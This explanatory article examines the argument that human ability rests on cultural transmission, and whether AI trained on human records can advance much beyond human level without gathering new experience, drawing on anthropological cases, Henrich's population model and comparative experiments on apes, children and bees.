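# Human intelligence as cultural transmission, and whether AI can pass human level without new experience

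## The argument, its premises and the terms it uses

Cultural transmission is the passing of skills, knowledge and habits from one person to another by copying, teaching and language. Many anthropologists and some psychologists regard it as the main reason humans have medicine and cities while chimpanzees, among their closest relatives, have neither. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have applied the idea to AI systems, which learn largely from what people have written down. On this view, AI systems acquire what humanity has already worked out, and further progress should be much harder once they have learned it.

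The idea often begins with a thought experiment. In a 1999 book, the psychologist Michael Tomasello imagined a child who grows up on a desert island without human contact, as Duke Magazine's *What Makes Us Human* recounts. Tomasello and Moll (2010), in *The Gap is Social*, expect that the child's mind would not differ much from an ape's. Despite having an ordinary human brain, such a person would presumably grow up with no language, few numbers, and only the tools that one individual could devise. The example makes it hard to say what "human-level" AI means, though forecasters use the phrase as if it named a quantity found in every person. It could mean what the islander can do, what a trained engineer can do, or what all engineers can do together with their libraries and laboratories.

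Nobody can run the experiment, and the nearest real cases are poor evidence. François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, wrote in an essay against rapid AI self-improvement that children raised in the wild "become effectively animals", though he granted that the evidence was scarce. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, draws a comparison with human eyesight. The visual part of the brain develops badly without light, but that doesn't mean the ability to see was stored in the light. Light was always present during evolution, so brain development could come to depend on it, and the same is true of other people. Isolation therefore shows that a growing mind needs company, but not how much of an adult's ability came from that company. Tomasello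 and Moll's wording allows for this, since their islander keeps an inborn "adaptation for absorbing culture" but has no culture to absorb.

### Learning from others and learning alone

Social learning means acquiring behaviour or knowledge from others, by copying, teaching or language, as when a child learns to count by reciting numbers after a parent. Individual learning means acquiring it by one's own trial, observation or reasoning, as when a child learns to catch a ball by trying repeatedly. Many animals do both. Cumulative culture, which is learned behaviour that improves over generations until no individual could have invented it alone, seems rare or absent outside our species.

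*Limits to Learning*, an online essay that sets out the whole argument, discusses the example of written numbers at length. Western Europe used Roman numerals for more than a thousand years, although they had no zero and made arithmetic clumsy. The Hindu-Arabic system that replaced them came from outside Europe, through Latin translations of Arabic mathematics in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Schoolchildren now learn in a few years a number system that generations of Romans, presumably no less able, never discovered.

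AI developers use two methods that loosely resemble these kinds of learning. Pretraining teaches a model to predict large amounts of text and other records, mostly made by humans. For example, given the first half of a sentence from a chemistry textbook, training adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to the word that actually came next. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, which makes actions that score well more likely. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, for instance, played against itself, and its training made the stronger moves more likely in later games.

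Trial and error requires a way to tell which attempts succeed. A verifier is a procedure that checks an attempted answer without human judgement, such as a test suite that runs a new program and reports whether its outputs are correct. A system with a verifier can make millions of attempts unattended.

### Five premises and a conclusion

The argument has five premises.

1. The human advantage over other animals rests mainly on transmitting learned behaviour.
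2. Generations of trial and error, more than reasoning, built the transmitted stock.
3. AI trained on human records inherits that stock.
4. Passing beyond the stock needs information that the stock does not contain.
5. That information comes only from new experience, which arrives at a limited rate.

The conclusion is that AI progress slows near human level, or advances only as fast as someone can gather new experience. New experience here means a system's observations of the results of its own actions, whether in the physical world, in a simulator or with a formal checker such as a program that tests proofs.

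Premises 1 and 2 come from anthropology. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that people depend on tools and practices too complex for one person to invent, and that people often do not know why the practices work. They argue against Steven Pinker and others, who give more credit to individual reasoning. On that view, people use mental models of cause and effect to devise traps, weapons and poisons as needed. A reader who agrees with Pinker has reason to doubt premise 2, and to think that a capable enough machine might reason its way to new technology.

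Language provides the link in premise 3. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) observes that people know far more than they have lived through, largely because others have told them. Large language models train by predicting that same language in written form. What they learn this way is surely incomplete, because much skill with tools and materials was never written down, and even a model that has read every welding manual has no practice with a torch.

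*Limits to Learning* supports the last two premises by comparing ways of learning to the gears of a car. Evolution is the lowest gear. Learning within a lifetime is faster, and imitation is faster still, because the copier skips the failures that came before the original discovery. The essay likens pretraining to this top gear. But a learner who has caught up with everyone has nobody left to copy and must go back to trial and error. The essay illustrates this with a choice between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. It also cites physics, where researchers once found new laws with equipment in the back yard and now need machines that cost billions of dollars.

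When readers of the essay objected and asked whether every practical task needs trial and error, its author conceded that predicting the motions of the planets does not, since one method covers most cases. A good deal of engineering also consists of calculating from known laws, so premise 5 is safer as a claim about many practical tasks than about all of them.

The step to the conclusion depends heavily on the words "limited rate". Every rate is limited, and AI slows down only if the limit is tight. AlphaGo Zero started from no human games and, within three days of self-play, was far stronger than any human player. *Limits to Learning* treats this as a special case, because a game is a simulation by design and yields practically endless data, whereas the world does not. MIRI draws the opposite lesson. It argues that human civilisation had no outside teacher either, so it too must have learned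 by a kind of self-play, and it sees no sharp line between that process and what AlphaGo Zero did. The comparison does show that a learner can build up a stock of knowledge without inheriting one, but it is weak evidence about speed. Civilisation took many thousands of years, and a faster computer would shorten the time people spent thinking, but not the time they spent waiting for crops to ripen and patients to recover.

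### Accepting some premises and rejecting others

A person can accept some of the premises and reject others. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), the two men disagree about which premises hold. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gives little weight to premise 1. He accepts that people copy their elders, but calls this a small addition to trial and error, and thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. He also rejects premise 3, arguing that a model that mimics people learns what a person would say, not what will happen. He insists on the need for experience more firmly than almost anyone, but does not expect a slowdown. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

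Patel, a podcaster, accepts the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that nobody could reason out how to hunt seals in the Arctic, and that each generation has to copy the last. He therefore sees pretraining as a sensible foundation, because it lets a model get some answers right, and trial and error can improve on those. Sutton plays down this cultural account, but both men expect the future of AI to lie in learning from experience.

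Someone could also accept premise 1 in full and reject premise 4. The records may hold a great deal that nobody has drawn out of them. For example, a result in one journal may answer a question in another, and axioms imply theorems that nobody has proved yet. An AI system might then go well past present human knowledge before it needed a new measurement, though how far depends on what one counts as new information. It is just as coherent to reject premise 1 and accept premise 4. A person may think an individual human brain is far more capable than an ape's, and still hold that no amount of intelligence will reveal the weight of a stone that nobody has weighed.

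Experiments on apes and children are evidence about premise 1, and perhaps premise 2. Whether they confirmed or overturned the cultural account, they would not affect the case for premises 4 and 5, which has to be made separately.

### Individual human level and civilisation level

The disagreement over the conclusion comes partly from the phrase "human level". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes and criticises the usual scheme, in which artificial general intelligence is roughly human-level across a wide range of domains and superintelligence exceeds human intelligence in practically all of them. The scheme does not specify whether the standard is one person or humanity as a whole.

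Individual human level is the performance of one skilled person who has learned what their culture offers. Civilisation level is what humanity can do collectively with all its records, specialists and instruments. The desert-island child reaches neither level, because even individual human level includes much that is learned from culture. This partly resolves the opening puzzle.

Whether a model is "beyond human" depends on whether it is compared with one person or with a whole field, so anyone who makes or denies the claim has to say which they mean. For example, a model that has absorbed every medical textbook, trial report and case history could know more medicine than any doctor alive, yet know no fact that is unknown to medicine. It would be beyond human compared with any single doctor, but it would fall short of medicine as a whole, which also has hospitals and laboratories for finding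 things out. The model might guess more accurately than a doctor which of two untested drugs will work better in patients, but only a trial would settle the question.

Chollet's position depends on the distinction between individual brains and civilisation. His summary, reproduced in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, places human intelligence largely outside the brain, in civilisation, and treats single brains as modules of it. On this view, a machine that outperformed one brain would have outperformed only one module. MIRI doubts that the word "individual" matters here, because a hundred cooperating agents and one large agent can have the same effects on the world. The doubt is fair up to a point, since AI systems are easy to copy and civilisation should be compared with a great many of them, equipped with their own instruments.

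If the standard is individual human level, the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Under premise 3, a model inherits the records of every field, which no person has ever held, so nothing in the argument stops it from surpassing each specialist in their own field. The barrier in premises 4 and 5 is the limit of what humanity has recorded, which is beyond the level of any individual. *Limits to Learning* plays down this gap, arguing that a reader gets most of the value of a hundred papers by skimming them and studying the best few. That is true for ordinary questions, but less so when the missing piece is in a paper the reader only skimmed, from a field they had never heard of.

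### What forecasters want to know

Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They disagree about how fast and how smooth it would be, and the argument bears on both. If all five premises hold and experience is slow to gather, takeoff takes longer, because each advance has to wait for results from the world. If premise 4 fails, or experience is quick to gather, takeoff could be short.

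An intelligence explosion is a burst of progress in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, some measures, such as agreements to share power and the reform of slow institutions, are feasible only before an intelligence explosion. A takeoff lasting many years would leave time for these measures.

Speed will probably also differ from field to field. Sutton distinguishes mathematics, where a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions, from the empirical world, whose consequences it has to learn. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that even unbounded cognitive ability would not overcome the limits in some domains, such as predicting how the human brain will behave. A forecaster who accepts the five premises should therefore expect AI to pass people early in mathematics and programming, where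 a verifier checks answers at computer speed, and late in a field like nutrition, where the answer may depend on what a diet does to the body over thirty years.

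## How learned behaviour accumulates across generations

Much of the evidence for the first two premises comes from the Arctic. Boyd and colleagues describe what readers would have to know to stay alive if they were alone on a beach on King William Island, in northern Canada, in November. Winter months there average between −25 °C and −35 °C. The Inuit of the region made their winter clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur has the right thickness, and sewed waterproof boots with bone needles that left holes narrower than the thread. They wintered on the sea ice in snow houses lined with skins, which kept the walls near freezing while the air inside reached 10 to 20 °C. The region has no trees, so they burned seal fat in stone lamps with moss wicks.

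To get the fat, they had to catch seals, which come up to breathe through holes in the ice. A hunter smelled the hole to check that a seal still used it, felt out the chamber underneath with a curved piece of antler, covered most of the hole with snow again and fixed a bit of down over the gap. Then he stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. He struck with a harpoon whose head came off on a line of braided sinew, and he held on until the seal tired, so someone who had mastered everything except the line would have lost the seal.

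Henrich applies the same reasoning to the whole species in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, Clarke and Heyes (2016) summarise his argument as being that people can live in so many habitats because of the tools and institutions that cumulative culture has produced, not because individuals are especially clever.

### Lost explorers and lost tools

Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island. When food ran short, the crews set off on foot, and every man died, from starvation, scurvy and perhaps lead from the food tins. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen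 spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds. His crew survived and completed the first voyage through the passage.

The two expeditions differed in more than their willingness to learn. Franklin had well over a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had six, and the island might not have supported a hundred sailors in one place even if they had been good hunters. Franklin's men also had only two years to learn what the Netsilik had developed over generations, and they had to experiment while cold and hungry. Even a perfect written manual would not have given them the practice that a Netsilik hunter had had since boyhood. The case shows that intelligent adults cannot quickly replace a local tradition, which supports premise 1. It has little bearing on premise 2, because it leaves open how the Netsilik's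 ancestors built up the tradition.

Boyd and colleagues mention Robert Burke and William Wills as a similar case. In 1861 they and their companion John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, on the way back from the north coast. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. The explorers then gathered and ground nardoo themselves, but Wills wrote in his diary that he ate plenty of it and still grew weaker. One explanation is that nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and that the Yandruwandha prepared the flour in a way that reduced the harm. Burke and Wills died, but King went to live with the Yandruwandha and was still alive when a search party reached him.

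If that explanation is right, the explorers adopted the food but not all the steps for preparing it. They were already exhausted and had little else to eat, though, so it is unclear how much the preparation mattered. The case is better evidence that partial copying is dangerous than that reasoning is useless.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test, because they were living in their own homeland. Explorers who wintered with them in 1853 and 1861 reported that they had no kayaks, bows or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used to catch fish. Their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep heat in. Apparently an epidemic in the 1820s had killed the older people who knew how to make these things, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks and bows but could not make them. Without the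 missing tools, they could not hunt the caribou around them and could hardly catch fish, and their numbers fell. In about 1862, migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population grew.

These people had about forty years, a lifetime of local experience and a clear idea of what they wanted to build, but they still failed. That is hard to explain if people can invent such tools through individual ingenuity when they need them. The reconstruction relies on a few travellers' reports, and the group was small, but most of the objections to the explorer cases don't apply here.

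### How small changes add up

Skills accumulate only if people do things in different ways, learners copy some of those ways more than others, and the favoured version survives long enough for someone to change it again. Boyd and colleagues illustrate this with the keel of the West Greenland kayak.

Inuit hunters paddled hard towards an animal and threw a harpoon over the bow. This did not work with guns, because the kayak veered off course while the hunter picked up his gun and aimed. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed. He then fixed a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose, but younger hunters copied it anyway, perhaps because Reimer was successful and respected. Their versions were crude, and out of embarrassment they mounted them below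 the waterline, where nobody could see them. This happened to keep the kayak steady enough for shooting, and fifty years of small improvements produced the modern keel.

Reimer understood his problem and reasoned well in borrowing an idea from another kind of boat, but the change that made it work was an accident. It spread because hunters could see that it helped. Richerson and Boyd (2020) argue in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* that individual learning matters most when an innovation is new, because there are still few examples to copy. In their view, modest intelligence applied by many people over many generations can produce things that no genius could invent alone. Premise 2 is therefore too simple if it treats trial and error as the opposite of reasoning, because people reason about the next small change even though none of them could have planned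 the accumulated result.

Copying can improve a tool even when the copier misjudges why it works. Suppose your uncle's bow shoots farther than yours. It is thicker, tapers less and has a different sinew plait, and you copy all three features, although only the plait makes a difference. As long as better bows tend to have better plaits, plaits will improve over the generations, and copying the irrelevant features will only slow the improvement. A learner who copies the bow from one expert and the plait from another can also end up with a better weapon than either expert has, without inventing anything.

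*The cultural evolution of technology*, by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, gives equally gradual examples from Europe and North America. European traders brought axes to North America whose heads had a light, rounded back, which made them hard to swing accurately and useless as hammers. American blacksmiths took at least a century to arrive at the heavier, flat-backed head that is now standard. The modern ship's rudder took more than five hundred years to develop, and probably began when Baltic shipbuilders combined a Norse rudder with the iron hinges used on castle and cathedral doors.

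This is still fast by the standards of biology. The same paper reports an analysis by the archaeologist Charles Perreault, who compared changes in fossil teeth and bones with 573 measured changes in objects such as pots, stone points and houses. The objects changed about fifty times faster per generation.

### Practices whose users do not know why they work

A practice is causally opaque when it works but its users do not know why. This matters for premise 2 because people who had reasoned their way to a practice would presumably understand it and could pass the explanation on.

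Food taboos in Fiji are a well-documented case. Many sea creatures in the Fijian diet contain toxins that are especially dangerous in pregnancy. Local taboos forbid pregnant and breastfeeding women to eat these species, and fewer women suffer fish poisoning as a result. The women agree on the taboos but give quite different reasons for them. According to Boyd and colleagues, they learn the taboos selectively from prestigious women and share little information besides the taboos.

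Bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide, shows why a learner may do well to copy a practice rather than rely on her own judgment. Long soaking and toasting make it safe to eat. Richerson and Boyd, who take the example from Henrich, point out that even amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the long term. A cook who stopped as soon as the bitterness had gone would save herself work and notice no immediate harm, so she would conclude from experience that the remaining steps were unnecessary.

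The third example, chilli peppers in meat dishes, is weaker. Chillies have antimicrobial properties, and people have to overcome an inborn dislike to enjoy them. But Boyd and colleagues claim only that the custom "likely protected" people from germs in food. People may simply have come to like the taste.

All these cases show that a practice can survive without an explanation, but it is less clear that they show how the practice began. A Fijian woman long ago may have noticed that her sister fell ill after eating moray eel while pregnant, and concluded that the eel was the cause. Her descendants could have kept the rule and forgotten the reason. That would be consistent with Steven Pinker's account, which credits individual reasoning with such discoveries. In their paper on technology, Boyd and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether cultural adaptation typically requires people to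 pass on an understanding of causes. Field examples cannot settle how common it is for people to follow practices they don't understand, because researchers pick the striking cases. Laboratory tests of copying without understanding are a more direct way to find out.

How children learn is some further evidence that people don't need to understand a technique to use it. In the societies that anthropologists have studied, older people typically discourage children's questions and rarely explain why they do things a certain way. Children practise adult tasks, often with toy tools, and experiment little.

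Someone who copies on trust, without being able to tell which steps matter, will also copy useless or harmful ones if they are common enough and not obviously bad. Boyd and colleagues suggest that people climb deadly mountains partly because they imitate those whom others admire. People therefore inherit mistakes along with discoveries, and often cannot tell them apart.

### Why copying alone does not help

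In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers published a simple model in which a species gains nothing from copying, even though copying spares individuals the trouble of finding things out for themselves. This result is known as Rogers's paradox.

Suppose that behaviour suited to current conditions brings in 10 units of food, and that working it out alone uses up 2. An individual learner always gains 8. While copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy has learned alone, so they gain almost 10, and natural selection favours copying. As copiers multiply, they increasingly copy one another. Because the environment keeps changing, copied behaviour is more likely to be out of date the longer the chain back to someone who learned it alone. Copying spreads until copied behaviour suits current conditions only 80 per cent of the time. Copiers then gain 8 on average, the same as individual learners, so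 selection stops favouring them and everyone does only as well as before anyone copied.

These copiers use information without producing any. Boyd and Richerson argued in 1995 that copying raises the average if it also makes a population better at producing new information. One way it can do this is by making individual learning more selective. A hunter may happen to see ice of a certain colour break up on a windy day, and learn something valuable with almost no effort. An animal that cannot copy has to learn everything for itself, including what is hard to learn or easy to get wrong, whereas a person who can copy learns alone only when the lesson is easy and clear. In the example above, learning that takes away 1 instead of 2 leaves the learner with 9, so the average can rise above 8.

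Copying also lets improvements build up. If a bow is reasonably good, about half of all small random changes to its dimensions will make it slightly better, whereas a large random change will almost always make it worse. Tinkering is therefore much easier than designing from scratch. People who copy their grandparents' best bow can spend their effort on the next improvement, instead of starting again from whatever bow their instincts suggest.

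Boyd and colleagues also use these models to predict that, where most people cannot solve a problem alone and conditions do not change too quickly, selection should favour people who follow common practice even when their own judgement points the other way, as people must when preparing manioc.

### Henrich's model of population size

If skills survive through copying, the number of people available to copy from might affect how much a society can retain. Henrich (2004) modelled this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In the model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck, error or experiment. The next generation then copies the most skilled of these learners.

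The model describes the learners' results by a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Two quantities describe the curve. The loss in copying, α, is the distance by which the most common result falls short of the teacher's skill. The spread, β, measures how widely the learners' results differ. A skill that is hard to copy has a large α. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is then

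change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula follows from two properties of the Gumbel curve. The best of N people can be expected to stand β ln N above the group's average, so learners who copy the best begin with that advantage. The average copy falls short of the teacher by a little less than α, because the long tail pulls the average up by 0.577β. Adding the advantage and subtracting the shortfall gives the formula.

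Skill stays level when the change is zero. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives ln N = α/β − 0.577, so the critical population is

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The skill improves if the population is larger than N* and decays if it is smaller. This critical population is about 616 for α/β = 7 and about 1,674 for α/β = 8, and it grows by a factor of about 2.7 with each further unit of α/β. The table shows what happens if a population of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, with β set to 1.

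| Skill | α/β | Critical population | Change per generation, N = 4,000 | Change per generation, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to copy | 7 | 616 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| Harder to copy | 8 | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.52 |

The same fall in population slows improvement in the easier skill but causes the harder one to decline, even though nobody has become less intelligent. A gifted person may occasionally reinvent the harder skill, but with so few learners, none is likely to copy it well enough to keep it going.

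β has a positive sign because the next generation copies only the best result, so variation among learners helps even when it comes from mistakes. Because the effect of population size is logarithmic, each additional person adds less than the one before. Doubling the population adds about 0.69β to the change in skill, whether it goes from 500 to 1,000 or from 5,000 to 10,000.

### Tasmania and the dispute over numbers

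Henrich built the model to explain why the Tasmanian toolkit was so small. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea cut them off. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed spears.

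Some of the difference seems to reflect loss. At the Tasmanian archaeological site of Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago, and then bone tools disappeared. Fish bones vanished from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago. Stone tools improved slightly, as the model predicts for easier skills. Tasmania had an estimated 4,000 inhabitants at European contact. Henrich estimates that a man or woman could learn from roughly 800 to 1,000 of them, counting only adults of the same sex because men and women did different work.

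Some archaeologists argue that the Tasmanians gave up these things because they no longer needed them. Grease on the skin, for example, might have kept them warmer than clothing. Henrich responds by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who hunted similar animals in a colder but otherwise similar climate. The Fuegians had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and remained in contact with groups farther north. The comparison is evidence against climate as the explanation, but it cannot separate the effect of population size from that of contact.

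Later studies of other societies seemed to fit the model. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd reported in 2010 that, among ten fishing and farming societies in Oceania, those with larger populations had more complex toolkits. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues found the same pattern in 40 farming and herding groups.

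Three years later, Mark Collard was among the model's critics. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) accept that people learn their skills from others but dispute that the number of learners determines how complex those skills can become. They first challenge the model's assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. In their simulations, population size has no effect on complexity if people copy only their parents or follow the majority, and if people copy at random, it has an effect only within a certain range of population sizes. They say most field studies find that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents.

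Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the same field studies show learning in two stages. Children learn first from their parents and later from more successful people, as when young Aka foragers in central Africa learn from great hunters. They add that Henrich had already accounted for learning from parents in 2004. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and a parent otherwise, the formula is multiplied by p, which slows change but leaves the critical population the same.

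That reply assumes that children match their parents on average, since the formula gives no change when p is zero. If children instead lose as much in copying a parent as in copying an expert, the advantage of choosing the best teacher shrinks as p falls, but the copying loss stays the same. If half of all learning came from parents, and the spread of skill stayed the same, the critical population for α/β = 7 would rise from 616 to roughly 380,000. Parents are surely easier to copy than that, given years of daily contact, so the real figure should be lower, but the critical population does depend on how people learn.

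Henrich's result may also come partly from using a Gumbel curve instead of a normal one, a suggestion that Vaesen's earlier *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) takes up. On a normal curve, very high performers are rarer, and the best person stands out less as the group grows. Henrich tried a logistic curve and found little difference, but its upper tail resembles the Gumbel's, so this was a weak test. The definition of complexity matters as well. Henrich treats a complex skill as one that is hard to copy. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) used Herbert Simon's definition, based on how much a thing's parts depend on one another, and found that population size then matters much less. They add that the available evidence cannot show which definition is right.

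Vaesen and colleagues say that bone points are the only objects the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. After giving them up, the Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were all harder to make. The critics call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich calls them crude rafts. Henrich could answer that the difficult skill was sewing warm clothes, for which people probably used some of the bone tools, but clothing rarely survives. The fish bones are uncertain evidence too, since they may have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich and colleagues deferred the Tasmanian case to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it.

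The wider evidence is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Two, including Kline and Boyd's, found the predicted effect, and six did not. Four of the six linked complex toolkits only to environmental risk, on the reasoning that people whose food supply may fail need more specialised equipment. Henrich and colleagues object that these studies used census figures, whereas the model concerns everyone who shares information, including people in neighbouring groups. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test until someone measures those contacts independently.

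Experimental results also conflict. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger or better-connected groups built up more skill. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Flight distance improved over the generations only for those who saw one predecessor's work, and they did about as well as people working alone. Those who saw the work of two or four had better planes available to copy but may have had too much to remember. Outside the laboratory, a learner can choose one good teacher and ignore the rest.

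Neither population size nor environmental risk fully explains the Inuit's tools. Inuit groups were small, yet their tools were among the most elaborate that foragers have made. Environmental risk could account for that, but the Polar Inuit lost their kayaks and bows while the Arctic remained just as harsh. The loss also doesn't fit a slow decline caused by low numbers, because the tools apparently disappeared when the people who could make them died, and came back when a few migrants showed the survivors how to make them.

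## Experiments on copying and reasoning in people and other animals

Nobody recorded how the ancestors of the Netsilik developed the harpoon line, so it is hard to know how much they reasoned out and how much they found by accident. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting small tasks, because they control what each learner sees and can measure what each one adds. But a makeshift basket takes five minutes to build, and no laboratory can keep people working long enough to produce anything like a kayak.

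### The same tests for apes and children

Human brains are about three times as large as those of great apes. If a larger brain makes an animal better at everything, children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of test. If people have a special talent for learning from one another, young children should be well ahead on social tasks but still about level on physical ones. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year and were several years from starting school.

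All of them did the same 16 tasks. The physical tasks included keeping track of a reward as its hiding place moved and judging which of two amounts was larger. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and solving a problem after watching someone else solve it. The table gives the percentage of correct responses, on average and for some of the tasks.

| Test | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
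|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Pulling in a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Social tasks, average | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The averages fit the second prediction. Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tests, and the children scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social ones.

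The individual tasks make the result less clear-cut. The tie on the physical tests depends partly on the stick task, which had only one trial. The children did better than the chimpanzees on the other three tasks about cause and effect, and without the stick task they would lead on the physical tests by about five percentage points. Their lead on the social tests depends heavily on the demonstration task, which had three trials. Without it, their lead over the chimpanzees would fall from 38 points to 20. The children's advantage would still be larger on the social tests, but they seem to have been better at some kinds of causal reasoning too. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

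The participants' ages also limit what we can conclude from the tie. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half and would later do far better. Some of that later improvement comes from teaching and some from brain growth, and tests at two and a half cannot separate the two.

The primatologist Frans de Waal and colleagues objected that the comparison put the apes at a disadvantage. The children were tested by a member of their own species with a parent present, while the apes had to interpret the behaviour of another species. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated this objection and cited earlier studies with the same social tasks, which gave no evidence that apes did worse with human partners than with other apes. The apes were also bolder than the children around new people and objects, and boldness did not predict social scores. The same people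 gave the physical tests, and the apes did well on those, which is further evidence that they were not generally ill at ease. But even a relaxed chimpanzee might find a human's gaze harder to follow than another chimpanzee's.

According to Herrmann and colleagues, dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, perhaps because people have bred them to live with humans. Dogs have no cumulative culture, so skill at reading people is not enough to produce one.

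In comparisons between species, a difference in training can look like a difference in ability. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee named Ayumu beat university students at a memory task. Numerals flashed on a screen for a fraction of a second before blank squares covered them, and Ayumu touched the squares in numerical order more accurately than the students did. But he had practised far more than they had, and later experiments found that people could match him after enough practice.

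### Learning what no individual worked out

The ability to learn from others matters more if animals use it to build on one another's solutions. In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues tested whether capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and children do this by giving them a puzzle box with three stages, each with a better reward than the last. Children reached the last stage, and only they showed evidence of imitating and teaching one another, according to Zwirner and Thornton's *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (2015).

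Zwirner and Thornton doubt that working through the stages of a puzzle box is much like improving a tool. They also point out that nobody stopped the children from teaching or imitating, so it is unclear whether the children would have failed without teaching or imitation. Children who are good at puzzles might also be good at explaining them.

Until recently, many researchers believed that only humans could learn from others what they could not discover alone. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, challenged this with a box containing sugar solution. To open it, a bee had to push aside a blue tab, which brought no reward by itself, and then push a red tab to turn the lid. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened a box.

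The researchers then trained some bees to open the box, which took about two days per bee. The bees would not touch the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. Next, the researchers paired 15 untrained bees with trained ones for up to 13 hours of foraging. Five of the 15 learned to open the box, although they had never received a reward for the first step.

All five had watched a demonstrator that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned the trick. The successful bees may therefore have learned something closer to one awkward movement than to two separate steps. The sample is small, and the failure of three colonies does not prove that no bee could solve the problem alone. Still, no bee succeeded in 72 hours without a demonstrator, while five succeeded in 13 hours or less with one,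 and this difference is hard to explain unless the bees learned socially.

Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported a similar result for chimpanzees in the same year. For months, two groups had a puzzle box and everything they needed to open it, but no chimpanzee opened it. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and others learned the skill.

The bees and chimpanzees in these two experiments learned behaviours that they could not work out individually. But humans had invented those behaviours, and no bee or chimpanzee added a further step, which accumulation would require.

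Animals sometimes make improvements that others keep. Bridges and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of homing pigeons flew the same journey repeatedly while the experimenters replaced one bird at a time. These pairs found efficient routes faster than fixed pairs or single birds, apparently because the newcomers brought fresh variations. But a pigeon could in principle have found the final route alone. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* raises the possibility that accumulation follows from passing behaviour along, without any special mental ability. Zwirner and Thornton summarise an experiment in which each baboon had to reproduce a pattern on a touch screen that came from the previous baboon's choices. Performance improved along the chains, and each chain developed its own patterns. This is a rather weak example of accumulation,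 since a baboon gains nothing practical from one pattern over another.

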